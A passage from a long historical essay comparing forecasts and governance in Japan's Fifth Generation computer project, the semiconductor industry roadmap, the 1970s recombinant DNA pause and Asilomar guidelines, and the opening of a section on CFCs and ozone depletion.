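Japan's industry ministry tried to choose the next kind of computer, but unlike the planners of France's reactors, it had no guaranteed customer. Its Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992, built much of what it had promised but sold almost none of it. From the early 1990s, the world's chip makers followed a shared timetable for making circuits smaller, and they met its targets for circuit size but not for chip speed.

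### The computer that Japan's ministry expected

In the 1970s Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) coordinated a research programme that helped Japanese firms dominate the market for memory chips. According to *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009), by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt, MITI hoped to repeat this success across the whole computer industry. It also wanted to answer the complaint that Japan only copied American technology.

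Between 1979 and 1981 about a hundred specialists from universities, firms and government laboratories held more than a hundred meetings to decide what to build. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reprints an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers. The committee considered scientific supercomputers and better workstations but settled on "knowledge information processing". Its computers would draw conclusions from a large store of facts and rules, whereas existing computers mostly did calculations.

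The committee thought the design of ordinary computers was an obstacle, since most had a single processor that carried out one instruction after another. The Fifth Generation machine would have about a thousand processors working at once. Programmers would write for it in a logic programming language, in which they state facts and rules and the computer looks for a proof of whatever the user asks.

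The committee chose Prolog, the best-known logic language, as its starting point because logic programming seemed to suit both reasoning and parallel machines. A logic program might contain the facts "Ana is a parent of Ben" and "Ben is a parent of Carla", and the rule "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y, and Y is a parent of Z". When a user asks who Carla's grandparents are, the computer finds that Ben is Carla's parent, then that Ana is Ben's, and answers "Ana". If the program lists both of Carla's parents, one processor can search her father's side while another searches her mother's.

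The Fifth Generation project aimed for 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second, where an inference is roughly one application of a rule. Workstations of the time performed about 100,000, so the machine had to be at least a thousand times faster. MITI spent about 8 billion yen on three years of basic research, then 22 billion on four years of component work, 21 billion on three years of prototype work and 3.6 billion on an added year of evaluation. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total as 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million. This was small by the industry's standards. Around 1990, MITI was spending about 7 billion yen a year on the project, while Japan's electronics and communications equipment makers were spending about 2,150 billion on research.

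### The alarm abroad

In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, an American pioneer of expert systems (programs that imitate a specialist's decisions), published *The Fifth Generation* with the science writer Pamela McCorduck. They predicted that expert systems would dominate computing by the 1990s and that the United States would fall behind without a national effort comparable to Japan's.

Other countries responded quickly. American firms formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The Defense Department began its Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed to develop machine intelligence within ten years and cost about $1 billion, more than twice as much as the Japanese project. Britain's Alvey Programme ran from 1984 to 1990. A paper by the Government of Canada (1984) expected such systems to change "virtually every field of human social and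 economic activity" and concluded that Canada should develop computers along broadly Japanese lines. These governments had largely taken their forecast from the same source, so their agreement was not strong confirmation of it.

John McCarthy, the inventor of Lisp, which American AI researchers preferred to Prolog, was much calmer. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) he had "little doubt" that the Japanese would succeed in building parallel machines for logic programming, which he considered straightforward engineering. He doubted that they would make intelligent processing of knowledge the centre of computing within ten years, because some of the goals needed "fundamental scientific discoveries that cannot be scheduled in advance". When he visited the project, he was told that no one was working on common sense, his own research field.

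McCarthy was right on both points, and Feigenbaum and McCorduck were wrong about the 1990s. Neither side gave probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score, and one good review doesn't show that McCarthy was a good forecaster in general. But he did forecast the engineering and the science separately, as Tetlock's nuclear specialists could separately check a country's materials and its motives.

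The Japanese machines failed to find buyers even in Japan, where no American programme could have stopped them. This weakens one possible defence of Feigenbaum's warning, that it proved wrong because America responded to it and stayed ahead.

### What the project delivered

The project's institute, ICOT, built five models of its parallel machine. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*, the largest had 512 processors, about half the planned number. In a 1993 assessment, Feigenbaum and the computer scientist Howard Shrobe reported a speed of about 150 million inferences per second, which is near the bottom of the target range. ICOT also wrote a complete operating system and trial applications in theorem proving, legal reasoning and genetics.

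The software was harder to develop than the planners had expected. Prolog tries one rule at a time, and if that leads nowhere it goes back and tries the next. This is difficult to spread over many processors that must exchange results as they work, so ICOT's researchers switched to a new kind of logic language with "committed choice". *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) explains that each rule in such a language begins with a test, and the computer follows only the first rule whose test succeeds. In the grandparent example, it might commit to Carla's father and never look at her mother's side, unless the programmer wrote that search by hand. The switch made parallel programs practical, but it gave up Prolog's automatic search, which was part of what had made logic programming attractive.

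By then ordinary computers had caught up. If ordinary chips double in speed every 18 months, they become about ten times as fast in five years. A special ICOT processor that was five times as fast as ordinary chips when it was designed, but took five years to get into a working machine, would then be half as fast as the ordinary chips on sale. Makers of ordinary chips could also spread the cost of each new design over millions of sales, while ICOT built a handful of machines. Off-the-shelf workstations outperformed the project's own while the project was still running.

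The planners could have allowed for the growth in the power of ordinary chips, which was already well known in 1981. But the committee set its target as a fixed number of inferences per second rather than as a multiple of the speed an ordinary computer would reach by 1992. Extrapolating that growth would have given them a useful baseline.

### Was it a failure?

The *New York Times* called the project "Japan's Lost Generation" in June 1992. The article, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the ministry had spent $400 million without producing technology that the computer industry wanted, and was offering the software free to anyone. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who headed the project, told the newspaper that critics had once called it reckless and now complained that it had failed to achieve "such grand goals".

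Foreign researchers who assessed the project that month were kinder. Shapiro (1992) thought ICOT had reached its technological goals and raised Japan's standing, but had not shown that logic programming was better than the alternatives. ICOT's own staff had developed the applications, which he called an artificial setup, and he thought people who needed the software should have developed them instead. The software also ran only on ICOT's machines, which limited its influence. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, wrote that an economist would have to call the project "a total failure" so far, but that this was the wrong test for basic research.

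These judges were not neutral. Shapiro had invented one of the first concurrent logic languages while visiting ICOT in 1982. At the evaluation workshop, speaker after speaker urged the two MITI officials in the room to keep the institute going. Shapiro described this, half jokingly, as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the officials by a "Logic Programming Mafia". Hewitt, who favoured a rival approach to programming, was harsher. He wrote in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) that MITI's strategy backfired because Japanese companies refused to turn ICOT's hardware into products.

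Assessments of the Fifth Generation project disagree mostly about which goal to judge it by. As research, it met much of its plan and trained a generation of Japanese computer scientists. The *Times* estimated that it trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. Ishikawa counts about 100 people on the project, but firms lent them for three years at a time, so several hundred may have taken part. The project failed as industrial policy, which was part of MITI's purpose in launching it. Bibel thought the economic impact might eventually be enormous, but more than 30 years later there is little sign of it.

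The committee was right that computers would need many processors, but expected this about 15 years too early. Manufacturers began putting several processors on each chip in the mid-2000s, when they could no longer make individual processors much faster. They had not predicted the timing of this slowdown in their own roadmap.

### How the chip industry drew up its roadmap

In 1991 American chip specialists met at a workshop called Microtech 2000 to set out what their industry would need over the next decade. Gordon Moore was then technology chair of the Semiconductor Industry Association, according to *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* (2021). The association published its first national roadmap in 1992 and new editions in 1994 and 1997. From 1998 Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan took part, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS).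 The last edition came out in 2016, and the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) replaced the ITRS.

Each edition of the semiconductor roadmap covered the next 15 years. Volunteers from chip makers, suppliers and universities wrote it in working groups, which numbered 16 by the early 2000s. Kahng, an engineer who helped lead the chip design group, explains that his group set the figures for how densely designers could pack a chip, how large and fast it would be, and how much power it would use. Other groups then worked out what factories would need to make such a chip.

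The main targets were "nodes", generations of manufacturing technology named after their half-pitch, which is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires in the densest part of a memory chip. The half-pitch shrank by about 30% with each node. Shrinking a circuit's length and width by that much leaves 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its area, so about twice as many circuits fit on the same chip. The ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) specifies that the half-pitch halves every two nodes. Starting from 180 nanometres, this gives 127, 90, 64 and 45, which engineers rounded to 130, 90, 65 and 45.

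A shared date for each node mattered because no company can make a new generation of chips alone. Each generation needs lenses, light sources, chemicals, measuring instruments and design software that all work at the new size. A lens maker that finishes two years before the chemicals are ready has spent its money but has no buyers. ITRS (2001) describes the American editions as "useful guidance" for suppliers and "clear targets" for researchers working on the later years.

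The roadmap's tables also used red cells, or "red bricks", to mark requirements with no known solution. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) gives a second definition of a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars of research.

### Targets for size

At first the industry was ahead of its own timetable. The 1994 edition scheduled the 180-nanometre node for 2001, and manufacturers reached it in 1999. It scheduled the 130-nanometre node for 2004, and they reached it about two years early.

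The next schedule, from 1999, was closer to what happened. Kahng's slides list targets of 180 nanometres in 1999 and 130 in 2002, falling by about 30% every three years to 35 in 2014. Extended at the same rate, the schedule gives about 17 nanometres in 2020. According to the 2020 roadmap, as EDACafe (2020) quotes it, the most advanced logic chips that year had wires 36 nanometres apart, which is a half-pitch of 18, so the extended schedule was within a nanometre. The comparison isn't exact, because the 1999 targets were for memory chips and the 2020 figure is for logic chips. IRDS (2021) also reports that the spacing of wires beat expectations in 2020, although the same body set the expectations and judged the result.

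Anyone scoring these targets has to ignore the names that manufacturers now give their chip technologies. Manufacturers sold the 2020 chips as "5-nanometre" technology, and the roadmap's editors complained that the number did not correspond to any meaningful measurement. Going from 180 to 18 nanometres allows about 100 times as many circuits in the same area, whereas taking the label literally and calculating from 180 to 5 would give about 1,300 times.

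### Targets for speed

The forecasts of clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, were much worse. Here is how successive editions expected it to grow:

| Edition | Expected growth in clock speed | Increase over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Doubling every three years until 2010 (26% a year) | 10 times |
| 2005 | 17% a year until 2022 | 5 times |
| 2007 | 8% a year | 2.2 times |
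| 2011 | 4% a year (on a slightly different measure) | 1.5 times |

Intel's fastest chip for personal computers ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004 and 4.4 gigahertz in 2014, an increase of 16%. Under the 2001 schedule, the successor to a 2-gigahertz chip from that year would have run at 16 gigahertz by 2010.

The reason was heat. The power a transistor uses is roughly capacitance × voltage² × clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that shrinking a transistor's dimensions by 30% also cuts its capacitance and the voltage it needs by 30%, while letting it switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half, and so does its area, so each square millimetre gets no hotter. By the early 2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage in proportion, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. If the voltage stays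 the same, power per transistor hardly changes while the area halves, so each square millimetre produces about twice as much heat with each generation.

Engineers had known about this limit for decades, but they didn't know whether somebody would find a way round it, as somebody usually had. The 2001 edition gave reasons why clock speed could not keep doubling with every node. But the editors did not add the limit on total power to their list until 2007, three years after Intel had cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz chip. In 2013 they acknowledged that they had repeatedly had to cut projections for more than five years ahead.

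The roadmap's figures were targets, and its editors warned that industry might not reach them. By the definitions used here it was a plan, and its red bricks openly marked where it might fail. But a designer who chose a chip to suit the figure of "17% a year until 2022" had no separate forecast to consult. The roadmap would have been more useful if it had given the probability of meeting each target.

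*Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) quotes two lessons from the physicist Paolo Gargini, who chaired the roadmap. He concluded that engineers had always found improvements that proved the predicted limits wrong, and that it would still be a mistake to believe there were no fundamental limits. Both are true, but they don't help anyone decide whether a particular limit is fundamental or one that engineers can overcome.

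### Why the roadmap did better

The semiconductor roadmap extended a measurable trend. It set half-pitch targets in nanometres, so a manufacturer knew whether it had met them. The Fifth Generation project's goal of "knowledge information processing" had no such test, and McCarthy complained in 1983 that the project had defined neither the level of intelligence it was aiming for nor its intended applications.

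The industry also published a new edition of the roadmap every two years, with updates in between, so it lowered a bad forecast for clock speed within a few years. ICOT adjusted its methods, most notably by replacing Prolog, but it did not reconsider its most important choice, to build special hardware for logic programs, until the project was nearly over.

Finally, the roadmap set a target size and date but let suppliers decide how to meet them. Several firms could try different solutions to the same unsolved problem, and the industry needed only one to work. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) points out that many chip products failed and many companies went bankrupt while the field as a whole advanced rapidly. MITI had committed to one approach, and McCarthy saw a risk in any such plan that the group with the best political skills would get its ideas adopted.

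The comparison is a little unfair to MITI, because inventing a new kind of computer is much harder than extending a trend that has held for decades. MITI's own memory-chip programme of the 1970s, which also pursued an established trend, succeeded. The difference in results may have more to do with the task than with who did the planning.

### Did the roadmap cause the trend?

A forecast can also come true because people act on it. The engineer Carver Mead, who did early studies of Moore's law, said the law is about human belief and that "when people believe in something, they'll put energy behind it". *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) repeats the common view that the law became a self-fulfilling prophecy.

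Suppose a lens maker must spend $100 million to be ready for the next node in 2004. It will earn $150 million if the other suppliers are ready too, but only $50 million if they aren't. If it thinks the others have a 40% chance of being ready, it expects to earn $90 million and doesn't invest. If a published roadmap raises that chance to 70%, it expects to earn $120 million and invests. The other suppliers make the same calculation about the lens maker, so they are all more likely to meet the target because they believe in it.

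There are good reasons to doubt that the shared roadmap explains most of the progress in semiconductors. Moore first described the trend in 1965, more than 25 years before anyone wrote a roadmap. Many other technologies, including solar panels, improved steadily for decades without a shared timetable on this scale. Manufacturers also beat the 1994 roadmap's targets by two years, and later editions moved the dates earlier to match. *A Universal Multi-Hierarchy Figure-of-Merit for On-Chip Computing and Communications* (2016) notes that the ITRS adjusted its predictions several times to fit the pace engineers observed. On this view, the roadmap mostly described a trend that was already under way.

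Clock speed is the best test of how far belief in a roadmap can make its targets come true. The same companies published targets for speed and transistor size in the same document, and they had as much reason to believe in one as the other. The speed targets failed once the voltage stopped falling. Belief in a target can get suppliers to invest at the same time, but they can meet it only if a technical solution exists.

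The roadmap probably helped suppliers have their products ready at the same time, which would have made each new node cheaper and less risky. Nobody knows whether it made the trend any faster, because nobody can observe a chip industry that had no roadmap. It also seems to have become less useful as a public timetable as fewer companies made the most advanced logic chips. By 2016 only four did, and they could settle dates directly with a few suppliers. IRDS (2020) reports that its timing for new nodes agrees with that of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. This agreement is weak evidence that either forecast is accurate, because ASML's machines largely determine when a new node can begin.

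## The pause and guidelines on recombinant DNA

In 1974 eleven American biologists asked their whole field to stop some of its most promising experiments, although nobody had been hurt. The experiments used recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms.

### Cutting and joining DNA

DNA carries a cell's instructions for making proteins. By the early 1970s biologists had enzymes that cut DNA at particular sequences, and some of these enzymes leave "sticky" ends. Two pieces cut by the same enzyme will stick together, even if one comes from a frog and the other from a bacterium.

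To copy a piece of DNA, a researcher joins it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and puts the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium can divide about every 20 minutes, producing billions of copies by the next morning. If the DNA contains a gene, the bacteria may also make the protein it encodes. At the time, people with diabetes injected insulin from pigs and cattle, and biologists hoped that bacteria would one day make human insulin.

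Most researchers used the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. It commonly lives in the human gut, where it can swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease.

The biochemist Paul Berg of Stanford University was the first to join DNA from two organisms, both viruses, according to Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab*. One of them, SV40, is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Berg planned to put its genes into *E. coli*, but he gave up the plan because colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and carry tumour genes into people. By 1974 there was an easier method, and other laboratories were writing to ask for plasmids. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some wanted to do the experiment Berg had abandoned, and that he recalled being "really shocked".

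### The letter of July 1974

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The group also advised researchers to think carefully before putting any animal DNA into bacteria, and asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest public funder of medical research, to test the hazards and write guidelines.

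"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" (1974) based its concern on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and acknowledged that the pause would delay or prevent some worthwhile research. It warned that some of the new molecules "could prove" hazardous but gave no probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the warning.

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It helped that only a few laboratories could do the work.

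Some biologists thought that caution could lead to more deaths than it prevented. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told an earlier meeting in 1973 that safety precautions would slow the search for a cancer cure and that "it behooves us to accept some risk", even if five or ten people died.

### Four levels of risk

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Most were scientists, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. As the historian Matthew Cobb (2025) writes in *Money and murder*, the researchers were excited about the discoveries and drugs that might follow, but terrified of creating new diseases by accident.

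They agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions to match the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels and a list of experiments that nobody should do yet:

| Risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
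| Low | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; restricted access |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves; air pressure that keeps germs inside; weakened bacteria |
| High | Some work that could make a dangerous microbe worse | Air locks; showers on leaving; treated waste |
| Deferred | DNA from the most dangerous microbes; toxin genes; cultures of over 10 litres that could make harmful products | Not to be done yet |

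One new idea was to breed weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would be less dangerous.

The organisers called their estimates of risk "difficult and intuitive" and wrote that many of the hazards might turn out to be less serious or less likely than they suspected. They knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survive outdoors and less about whether added DNA would help or hinder them.

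### Objections from both sides

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but turned against regulation at Asilomar. According to Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, he heckled that nobody could even measure the risks. He thought there was no danger and that everyone should get on with their experiments. He later said he regretted signing the letter.

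Others thought Asilomar had been too lenient. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff, whose work had helped Watson find DNA's structure, wrote to *Science* in 1976 that no one can recall a new form of life after releasing it. He thought it reckless to use a bacterium that lives inside people, and he questioned whether a few scientists had the right to make changes nobody could reverse. Robert Sinsheimer of the California Institute of Technology worried about mixing the genes of bacteria with those of higher organisms, which he thought evolution had kept apart.

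Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, argued in an open letter to the Asilomar participants that the public should help make decisions about the research, because laboratories affect the people around them. Cobb writes that the scientists there eventually accepted rules partly because they feared the government would impose harsher ones.

When nobody could estimate a risk, Watson took that as a reason to carry on, while Chargaff took it as a reason to stop. Neither made a forecast precise enough to score, but experiments could test for some of the feared hazards.

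### The NIH guidelines

NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, after what Singer, one of the Asilomar organisers, described as a year and a half of intensive committee work. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (a sealed laboratory like those used for the deadliest germs). They also graded bacteria by how unlikely the strains were to survive an escape, so a researcher who used a weaker strain could sometimes work in a less elaborate laboratory. According to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, the rules were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

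The guidelines covered NIH's own laboratories and those it funded. NIH (1976) expected other laboratories in the United States and abroad to adopt them too. Federal agencies that used or regulated the technique later formed a joint committee, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) reports, but private companies remained free to ignore the guidelines.

### Testing the hazard

Most researchers used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which had lived in laboratories for decades. In 1975 British researchers reported that K-12 fed to volunteers disappeared from their guts within about a week. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence. They heard that K-12 did not cause dysentery even after researchers had given it genes from the bacterium that does. They concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to start an epidemic, whatever DNA a researcher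 put into it.

The most direct test used polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours. It infects mice easily, and a blood test for antibodies can detect even a mild infection. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH wanted to know whether bacteria carrying the virus's DNA could infect a mouse. The 1974 letter had asked scientists to put off this kind of experiment, so the team worked in a P4 laboratory.

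Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, first tested how infectious polyoma DNA was on its own. Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice, although less than a thousandth of a microgram could still do it. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected. This was reassuring because an accidental infection would be more likely to come from swallowing bacteria than from injecting them.

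The team then put the complete viral DNA into a weakened strain of K-12. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, and none of the mice became infected. Injecting DNA that carried two copies of the virus's genes end to end did cause infections, but this DNA was far less infectious than the virus itself. Putting a tumour virus into bacteria therefore made it much less dangerous to mice.

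The polyoma experiments used one virus, one bacterial species and one animal species. They could not show what would happen if bacteria in a person's gut made a toxin or a hormone. But they were a demanding test of fears about tumour viruses, because a small amount of polyoma can infect a mouse and the researchers could detect it.

A discovery in 1977 also lowered the estimated risk. Biologists found that most animal genes contain stretches that the cell has to cut out before making a protein. Bacteria can't cut them out, so a random piece of animal DNA will rarely make a working animal protein in *E. coli*.

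Revised NIH guidelines took effect in January 1979, two months before the polyoma papers appeared. They exempted some experiments and lowered the containment level for many others, including work with tumour viruses. From 1980 most experiments with K-12 needed only P1 precautions. NIH has since tightened other parts of the guidelines, and it still requires every institution it funds to follow them.

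### What the organisers foresaw and what they missed

The Asilomar organisers wrote that the technique would probably transform molecular biology and have important practical uses, and it did both. American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria in 1982, and vaccines and pest-resistant crops followed. The organisers also expected weakened bacteria to be available "in the near future". The biologist Roy Curtiss and his team at the University of Alabama needed more than a year to produce a strain that NIH would certify.

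The 1975 "Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules" said that large-scale use of the technique in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems. It also said that many of the hazards might prove smaller than feared, and many did. Firms now grow recombinant bacteria in tanks of thousands of litres, and nobody has reported the kind of epidemic that worried people in 1975.

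Their statement did not mention patents. Cobb writes that Berg was horrified to learn, a few weeks before the conference, that Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on a key method. If the participants had known, their offer to regulate themselves might have looked like a way to get rich.

The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, because an international treaty banning them was about to take effect. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a large, secret biological weapons programme, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

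### What the pause and the rules cost

The pause lasted seven months, but the rules kept most laboratories from doing recombinant DNA work with tumour viruses until January 1979, four and a half years after the letter. The total delay to the field is hard to estimate because many laboratories were still learning the methods and would not have been ready in 1974.

Some individual delays are documented. The historian Scheffler (2025) reports in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere while they waited for a suitable laboratory. The MIT virologist David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped organise Asilomar, wrote in 1977 that "We need to be cloning now" and complained that local rules prevented work that NIH allowed.

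Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist trying to clone the gene for human insulin, feared that the rules would slow him down, so he took his experiment to a British biological warfare laboratory. His samples turned out to contain rat insulin. Meanwhile, Genentech, a small California firm, was working with researchers who built the human gene from chemicals, which the rules restricted much less than using natural human DNA. The team announced success in September 1978. The rules therefore probably had more effect on who first made human insulin than on when it was made.

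### Public trust and local bans

Berg believed that scientists earned the public's trust because the people warning about the risks had the most to gain from ignoring them. Congress considered several bills in the late 1970s to regulate the research and passed none. This is some evidence for his view, although universities and scientific societies also lobbied hard against the bills.

The scientists still faced local bans. In June 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, read a newspaper story about a P3 laboratory that Harvard planned to build. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium on all recombinant DNA research and appointed a review board of residents, including doctors and clerical workers. The board allowed the research in January 1977 under stricter rules than NIH's, and the city banned P4 work.

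When scientists assured the public that the risks were under control, they also told people that there were risks. In 1981, when a biotechnology firm called the Genetics Institute tried to open in Somerville, next to Cambridge, an alderman asked its scientists how they thought local people felt, if scientists like them had been frightened five years earlier. Somerville refused to issue a permit. Years later, Cambridge firefighters responding to an alarm at another firm, Biogen, refused to enter the building.

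Biotechnology executives predicted that local regulation would damage their industry, and in 1982 the *New York Times* attributed California's early lead partly to its looser rules. Genentech chose South San Francisco partly to avoid demands for regulation. But Biogen chose Cambridge in 1980, despite a warning from one of its investors about the rules there. According to Scheffler, Biogen's managers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and they preferred a city with strict but settled rules to one where the debate had not started. They asked Cambridge for one permanent approval, with inspections, because an annual review might have closed a plant that had cost millions.

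Greater Boston now has the densest cluster of biotechnology firms in the world, and 90 communities there had their own rules by 2024. The executives were wrong that strict local rules would drive the industry away, at least in Boston. Scheffler argues that the rules helped by making investment less risky. The rules may have helped, but two leading research universities would have attracted firms anyway, and there is no similar city without rules to compare with Boston.

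### False alarm or sound precaution?

According to Clark's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (2025), the historian Luis Campos describes three competing accounts of Asilomar. In the first, responsible scientists governed themselves well. In the second, they disrupted their own research for no good reason. In the third, a small elite protected itself from outside control.

The outcome supports people who call the episode a false alarm. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) write in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the fears appear to have been "greatly overstated". In a 2008 essay quoted in *Asilomar '75* (Evilutionary Biologist, 2008), Berg wrote that none of the countless experiments done over 33 years was known to have endangered public health.

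Researchers tested the feared hazard directly, and thousands of laboratories then did similar experiments with few precautions. So scientists can't claim that their warning prevented the disaster they feared, as Kennedy's defenders can claim about his warning on the spread of nuclear weapons. We can learn less from this record about the most dangerous experiments, such as those with toxin genes, because laboratories still restrict them.

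But a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out not to exist. Suppose that in 1974 the postponed experiments had seemed to have a one in 1,000 chance of starting an epidemic that killed 100,000 people. The expected toll would have been 100 deaths, so a seven-month pause would have been worthwhile unless the delay to medicine led to more deaths than that, as Black feared it might. Yet the alarm would have turned out to be false 999 times out of 1,000. Nobody in 1974 could have known the real numbers, which is why Berg and his colleagues asked for experiments.

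The 1974 letter and the Asilomar recommendations were probably sound. The pause was short, it covered a few kinds of experiment, and the organisers expected to change the rules as they learned more. The strict guidelines of 1976 are harder to defend. NIH went beyond the Asilomar recommendations after the first studies had suggested that K-12 survived poorly, and it took two and a half more years to relax the guidelines.

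Berg thought Asilomar had succeeded, and *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) described it as the beginning of an exceptional era for science and for public discussion of science policy. The science-policy scholar Benjamin Hurlbut thinks its real legacy is the idea that scientists should regulate themselves. He notes in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that people still hold up the meeting as a model, and that some who propose pausing AI development cite it. Campos's third account therefore matters. The scientists judged the hazard reasonably well, but they had also decided which hazards to discuss and who would attend.

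### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. The meeting covered too many subjects for a single statement, so participants afterwards drafted "entreaties", or requests for consideration, and the organisers published any that at least 10% of attendees endorsed. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that 27 passed. An entreaty needed only about 30 supporters, so its publication doesn't show that most participants agreed with it.

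Biosafety Now, a campaign group, reports in *spineless again* that the participants broadly agreed on red lines for biological weapons and for "mirror life", bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules found in nature. They agreed much less about releasing engineered organisms to help conservation. Kosmehl (2025), a campaigner who attended, summed up the new spirit in *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"* as "Move fast, don't ask questions".

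The virologist Michael Imperiale, who led the discussions of AI and biotechnology with two colleagues, doubted that scientists could repeat the 1975 meeting. He told Connecticut Public (2025) that very few people did such work then, but the tools are now cheap and widely available. He also thinks that researchers should no longer make these decisions alone. Participants discussed the recent example of Evo 2, an AI model that predicts and writes DNA sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but within a month of its publication a user had added them back and put the new version online.

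## The Montreal Protocol and the predicted costs of regulation

The biologists at Asilomar feared a hazard that later proved small in experiments. In the same years chemists warned that a group of industrial gases would thin the ozone layer. They were right, and the damage over Antarctica was far worse than they had calculated. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut production of these gases, and every UN member has since ratified it.

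Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, and to clean electronic parts. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Experts forecast how much ozone CFCs would destroy, what it would cost to replace them and how soon the ozone layer would recover.

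### How CFCs destroy ozone

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what happens to CFCs after people release them:

1. CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe to use. Rain doesn't wash them out of the air, so they last for decades and slowly spread up into the stratosphere.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there knocks a chlorine atom (Cl) off the CFC molecule.
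3. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom can then attack another ozone molecule. It can destroy thousands before it ends up in a harmless compound such as hydrogen chloride. Because CFCs last so long, they would go on destroying ozone for decades after people stopped releasing them.

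### Estimates of the damage, 1974 to 1984

The two chemists predicted that ozone could fall by 7 to 13% over the next 100 years, according to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992). The US National Academy of Sciences then published four estimates of the eventual loss. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reports those from 1976 and 1979, and a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) lists the other two:

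| Year | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% |

The estimates changed so much because ozone loss depends on how long each chlorine atom stays free, which in turn depends on the rates of dozens of reactions that laboratories kept remeasuring. Modellers also began to include other gases, some of which tend to raise ozone. According to Reason, by 1984 the Academy thought that total ozone might even increase.

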